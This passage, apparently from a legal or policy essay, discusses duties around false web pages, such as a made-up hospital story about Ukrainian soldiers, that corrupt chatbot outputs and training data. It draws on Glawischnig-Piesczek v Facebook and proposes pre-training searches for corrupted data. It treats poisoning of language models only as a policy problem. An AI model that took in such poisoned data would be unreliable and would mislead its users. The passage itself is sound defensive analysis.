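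The provider would also have to deal with the eleven copies. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove posts equivalent to one already found illegal, if the host could identify them without making a fresh judgement. A notice rule for chatbots could have the same limit, so that the provider would look for close copies of the hospital story but not for every false claim about Ukrainian soldiers.

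Notice is much less effective for training. If the developer had started training on 1 April with these pages in its data, the hospital's complaint would have arrived four days after training began. The developer might restart a run that had barely begun, but it would be unlikely to do so for one story after three months of training. It is therefore reasonable to require developers to search for corrupted data before training, using methods that match the risk, and to require chatbot providers to act quickly on notice. The provider should also have to pass the complaint on to the developer, so that the same twelve pages aren't used to train the next model.
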